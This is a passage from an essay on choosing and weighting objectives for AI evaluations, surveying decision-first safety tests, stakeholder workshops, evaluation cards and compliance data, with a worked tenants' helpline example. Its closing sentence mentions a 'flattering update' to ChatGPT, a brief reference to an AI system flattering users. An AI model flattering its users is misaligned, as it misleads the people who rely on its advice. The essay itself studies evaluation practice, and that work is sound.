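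Simon and Siebert recommend much the same order as Bond and colleagues. MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* advises people to write their own list first, have an AI system propose another, and then merge and refine the two. This method would suit an evaluation team that wants a master list for a new kind of product and has no existing list to borrow.

The methods researchers have proposed for AI evaluation come mostly from security, product design and measurement theory. They overlap with Keeney's, but few of them involve asking why each objective is important.

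### Starting from the decision

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, propose that safety testers begin with the decision that the test must inform. In their example, an official has to decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers with no cybersecurity training to attack critical infrastructure. The method has four steps:

1. Define the decision. Experts will interpret the results for the official, who is concerned only with the coming year and one jurisdiction.
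2. Describe the threat. The official worries about insiders, meaning developers who already work at the infrastructure.
3. Identify the capability that matters most. Insiders can already program and know the target, so the testers concentrate on whether the AI system can help them move from one computer to another inside the network while running malicious code.
4. Set a threshold. One possibility is that the system can do this with a high probability of escaping standard security software.

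Each step narrows the test, which saves work and makes the test's limits visible. Anyone who reads the second step can see that a system that passes could still help an outsider who needs to find a way into the network. But the method starts after somebody has decided that cyberattacks are the concern. It doesn't cover what else the official wants, such as the benefits of allowing the system. Gekker and colleagues offer the method as advice from practitioners and say it would be valuable to test it experimentally in future.

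They also want a threshold to be easy to measure, closely connected to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a system has crossed it. For that reason they prefer limits on capabilities to limits on risk. Their reasoning raises a serious objection to judging AI systems by fundamental objectives. Nobody can count attacks before the system is released, so the only workable test for release is often a means objective that can be measured.

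The objection is largely right, and it is compatible with Keeney's rule, which excludes a means only when the evaluation already measures the end it serves. But a gate of this kind needs a written explanation of how it relates to the end. If the official writes that insiders cannot hide their movements without help from AI, and investigators later catch several who hid theirs with ordinary tools, the official will know that the threshold should be reviewed.

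### From complaints to things evaluators can observe

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process for organisations adopting AI. The team first gathers information about the system, the work it will be part of, and the people it will affect. It then uses interviews, workshops, surveys and documents to find out what matters to them. Next it turns their concerns into "constructs", defined properties, behaviours or outcomes that evaluators can observe, and describes how the system could affect each one in practice. The result is a short "context brief" that sets out the evidence the evaluation needs and what remains uncertain.

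Their example is an invented publicly owned railway with 1,000 employees. It wants an AI system to rank applicants for jobs as rail operations controllers, with a chatbot that recruiters can ask about each candidate. The worry that the tool creates extra work becomes a construct called productivity, and the worry that staff will lose their skills becomes one called over-reliance. The team also writes down how over-reliance might arise: recruiters are short of time, see the top-ranked applicants first, and get used to trusting the ranking. To detect this, the evaluators would have to watch recruiters at work and record how often they overrule the system, because testing the ranking model alone could not reveal it.

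This is more practical than a means-ends network in one respect, because it specifies what evaluators should look for and where. But it doesn't separate ends from means, which weakens the railway example. The four constructs are productivity, over-reliance, accountability and fairness. Fast and consistent shortlisting is presumably important because the railway needs controllers who keep trains safe and on time. The brief does include the risk that the system may select for the wrong skills, but none of the four constructs covers how well the new controllers do their jobs. The brief's list of stakeholders also leaves out the applicants, although an earlier part of the example includes them.

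Holmes and colleagues have proposed the process but leave trials to future work, and they accept that an invented case can't replace evidence from real organisations. They also expect practical difficulties because many organisations lack staff with the right skills, and internal documents are often incomplete or out of date.

### Workshops with cards and poker chips

In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) tried their method on real people, though only three at a time. They used Aerial, an app that predicts flare-ups of the serious lung disease COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) and advises patients on what to do.

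In the first workshop, three people from the researchers' own institute discussed fictional situations and what the app should do in each. They had plenty to say but found it hard to name values, so the facilitator translated their examples into values and checked these with them where possible. The researchers sorted the remaining comments afterwards and arrived at ten values, including patient autonomy, privacy and pressure on healthcare. This kind of translation probably loses some meaning. *Conflict Transformation and Management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees* (2023) lists lost information among the known limitations of arranging people's values in a tree.

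A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD took part in the second workshop. The researchers had used published studies to break three of the values into measurable factors, such as pain and stress, and written each on a card. The participants chose the three most important factors and ranked them. They then placed coloured poker chips along a five-point scale for each factor to show when the app should recommend care at home, medication, or contacting a professional. Finally, they discussed how the factors affected each other and when to make exceptions.

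The researchers wanted these judgements to design the app, but an evaluator could also use them to test it. If the participants agreed that a certain level of breathlessness calls for a doctor, the evaluator can enter a patient at that level and see what the app recommends.

None of the researchers' cards listed breathlessness. The participants wrote it on a blank one, explaining that it is a more typical symptom of COPD than pain, and it became one of their top three. Blank cards are an easy safeguard in case the master list leads people to overlook something obvious.

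The results also depended on who took part. In the first workshop, one participant said that a COPD patient should not go to the doctor for every cough, and pressure on healthcare became one of the ten values. The clinicians in the second workshop agreed that the app should ignore staff shortages. A health ministry might well agree with the first group. The workshops show that people can do the exercise in an afternoon, but they had too few participants to show whether it produces a better app or a better evaluation.

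### Recording the objectives and checking the claim

People who read an evaluation later also need to know what it was for. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information about a model, a benchmark and the test runs in one record. Its reporting framework draws on 52 papers and begins with the evaluation's goals, what it is meant to measure, and the context.

This proposal has gone furthest in practice. The researchers built the system and applied it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7 percent of the items in their scheme. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. These figures show that public reporting is poor and that the system can detect this on a large scale. They do not show whether a hospital that reads a card makes a better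 decision.

A card can only list objectives that someone has already chosen. If a city never asked tenants what they wanted from a helpline, even a complete and accurate card would describe an evaluation designed without their input. A careful reader might notice the omission but couldn't learn from the card what the tenants wanted.

Sometimes the data exist before anyone has chosen an objective. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses figures that companies collect for regulators and others then use to compare systems. California, for example, has required companies testing driverless cars to report "disengagements", in which the automated system stops driving and a person takes over.

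Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators write down their claim before they interpret the data. They then have to explain:

- how the recorded event relates to the ability they are making a claim about
- how many opportunities there were for the event to happen
- which conditions the claim covers
- how people recorded and classified the events
- who had access to the data, and who chose the comparison

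Suppose one company reports a disengagement every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, and another reports one every 2,000 miles in a busy city centre. These figures don't establish that the first company's cars are safer, because the companies drove on different roads and a cautious company may tell its test drivers to take over early. Tracked over time, the figures could still help a regulator notice that one company's cars were getting worse on the roads they normally use.

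The contract is purely conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that it prevents bad comparisons. It may be most useful for making people think early about what to record, such as how many stopped school buses a robotaxi encounters.

### When the groups disagree

Evaluators with a complete list of objectives still have to decide how much each one should count. Stakeholders disagree about this, and no set of weights is neutral, including equal weights.

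Bond and colleagues suggest that a public body collect objectives from each group separately, combine them, and send every group the combined list with a record of how it treated that group's contributions. Amsterdam's Participation Council would have learned from such a record, before the pilot, that the city did not plan to test for the council's main objection, though the record would not have made the city agree with the council.

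Evaluators can also report a separate verdict for each group. The closest published argument for this comes from outside AI evaluation. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recommends presenting value mainly as a profile of separate parts, and stating who sets the weights and minimum standards.

For the tenants' helpline, suppose the finance officers weight speed at 0.5, caller rating at 0.2 and problems solved without harmful error at 0.3. Tenants with minor questions choose 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and tenants facing eviction choose 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The third option, the mixed service that passes eviction calls to a person, scores 0.8 on all three objectives.

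| Group | AI system | Staffed line | Mixed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance officers | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Tenants with minor questions | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Tenants facing eviction | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Average of the three | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

If the city had only the first two options and looked only at the average, it would conclude that the choice hardly mattered. The separate rows show that it matters a great deal to tenants facing eviction. They also show the appeal of the mixed service, which is the best option for two groups and very nearly the best for the third.

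Separate verdicts also have weaknesses. Somebody still has to decide what to do when they conflict. The result also depends on how the analyst chooses the groups. Tenants have two rows here, but would have only one if the analyst had treated them as a single group. A difference of 0.1 may also matter more for one group than for another. The table is still less misleading than the average alone, because it shows who would lose from each choice.

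A sensitivity check can show which disagreements are worth pursuing. Analysts usually vary the weights, but they can also remove one objective at a time. In the original comparison, with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the staffed line beats the AI system by 0.725 to 0.675. It still wins if the analyst removes either speed or caller rating and rescales the other weights. It loses only if the analyst removes the problems-solved objective. Councillors who disagree about whether to include caller ratings therefore don't need to settle that question for this decision.

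### When to stop listing

Another objection is that long lists of objectives delay useful systems. Every extra objective needs a measure, a test and perhaps another meeting. If the system would prevent injuries or answer calls that nobody answers now, people suffer while they wait for it.

Listing the objectives takes little time. The first experiment in 2008 took about 15 minutes, and the COPD workshops took two hours and two and a half hours. Testing takes more work, but evaluators don't have to test everything on the list. Bond and colleagues give the example of a decision with 30 objectives, of which perhaps 19 help people think of new options, eight help rule out obviously bad ones, and only five go into the formal comparison. The others may be unimportant, or their implications may be clear without further analysis.

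Some simple arithmetic can also indicate when to stop. Suppose one option leads another by L on the weighted total, and the evaluators have forgotten an objective on which the losing option scores 1 and the winner scores 0. The forgotten objective reverses the verdict only if its weight is more than

L/(1 + L)

The staffed line's lead over the AI system was 0.05, so a forgotten objective with slightly less than 5 percent of the weight could reverse it. The city should keep asking what objectives are missing, especially among people it has not yet consulted. For tenants facing eviction, the lead was 0.26, and a forgotten objective would need about 21 percent of the weight even in this extreme case. If nobody can think of an objective that might deserve that much weight, a longer list will probably not change the verdict for that group.

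The list may also go out of date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the most advanced AI systems have many purposes and that developers keep updating them, so it is unclear when an organisation knows enough to set its objectives. This problem is harder for the developer of a general chatbot than for a city buying a helpline. A developer can at least set objectives for each release and decide in advance what would make it reconsider them, such as a large change in how people use the product. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a reason to review its launch tests before the flattering update, because more people were turning to ChatGPT for personal advice.
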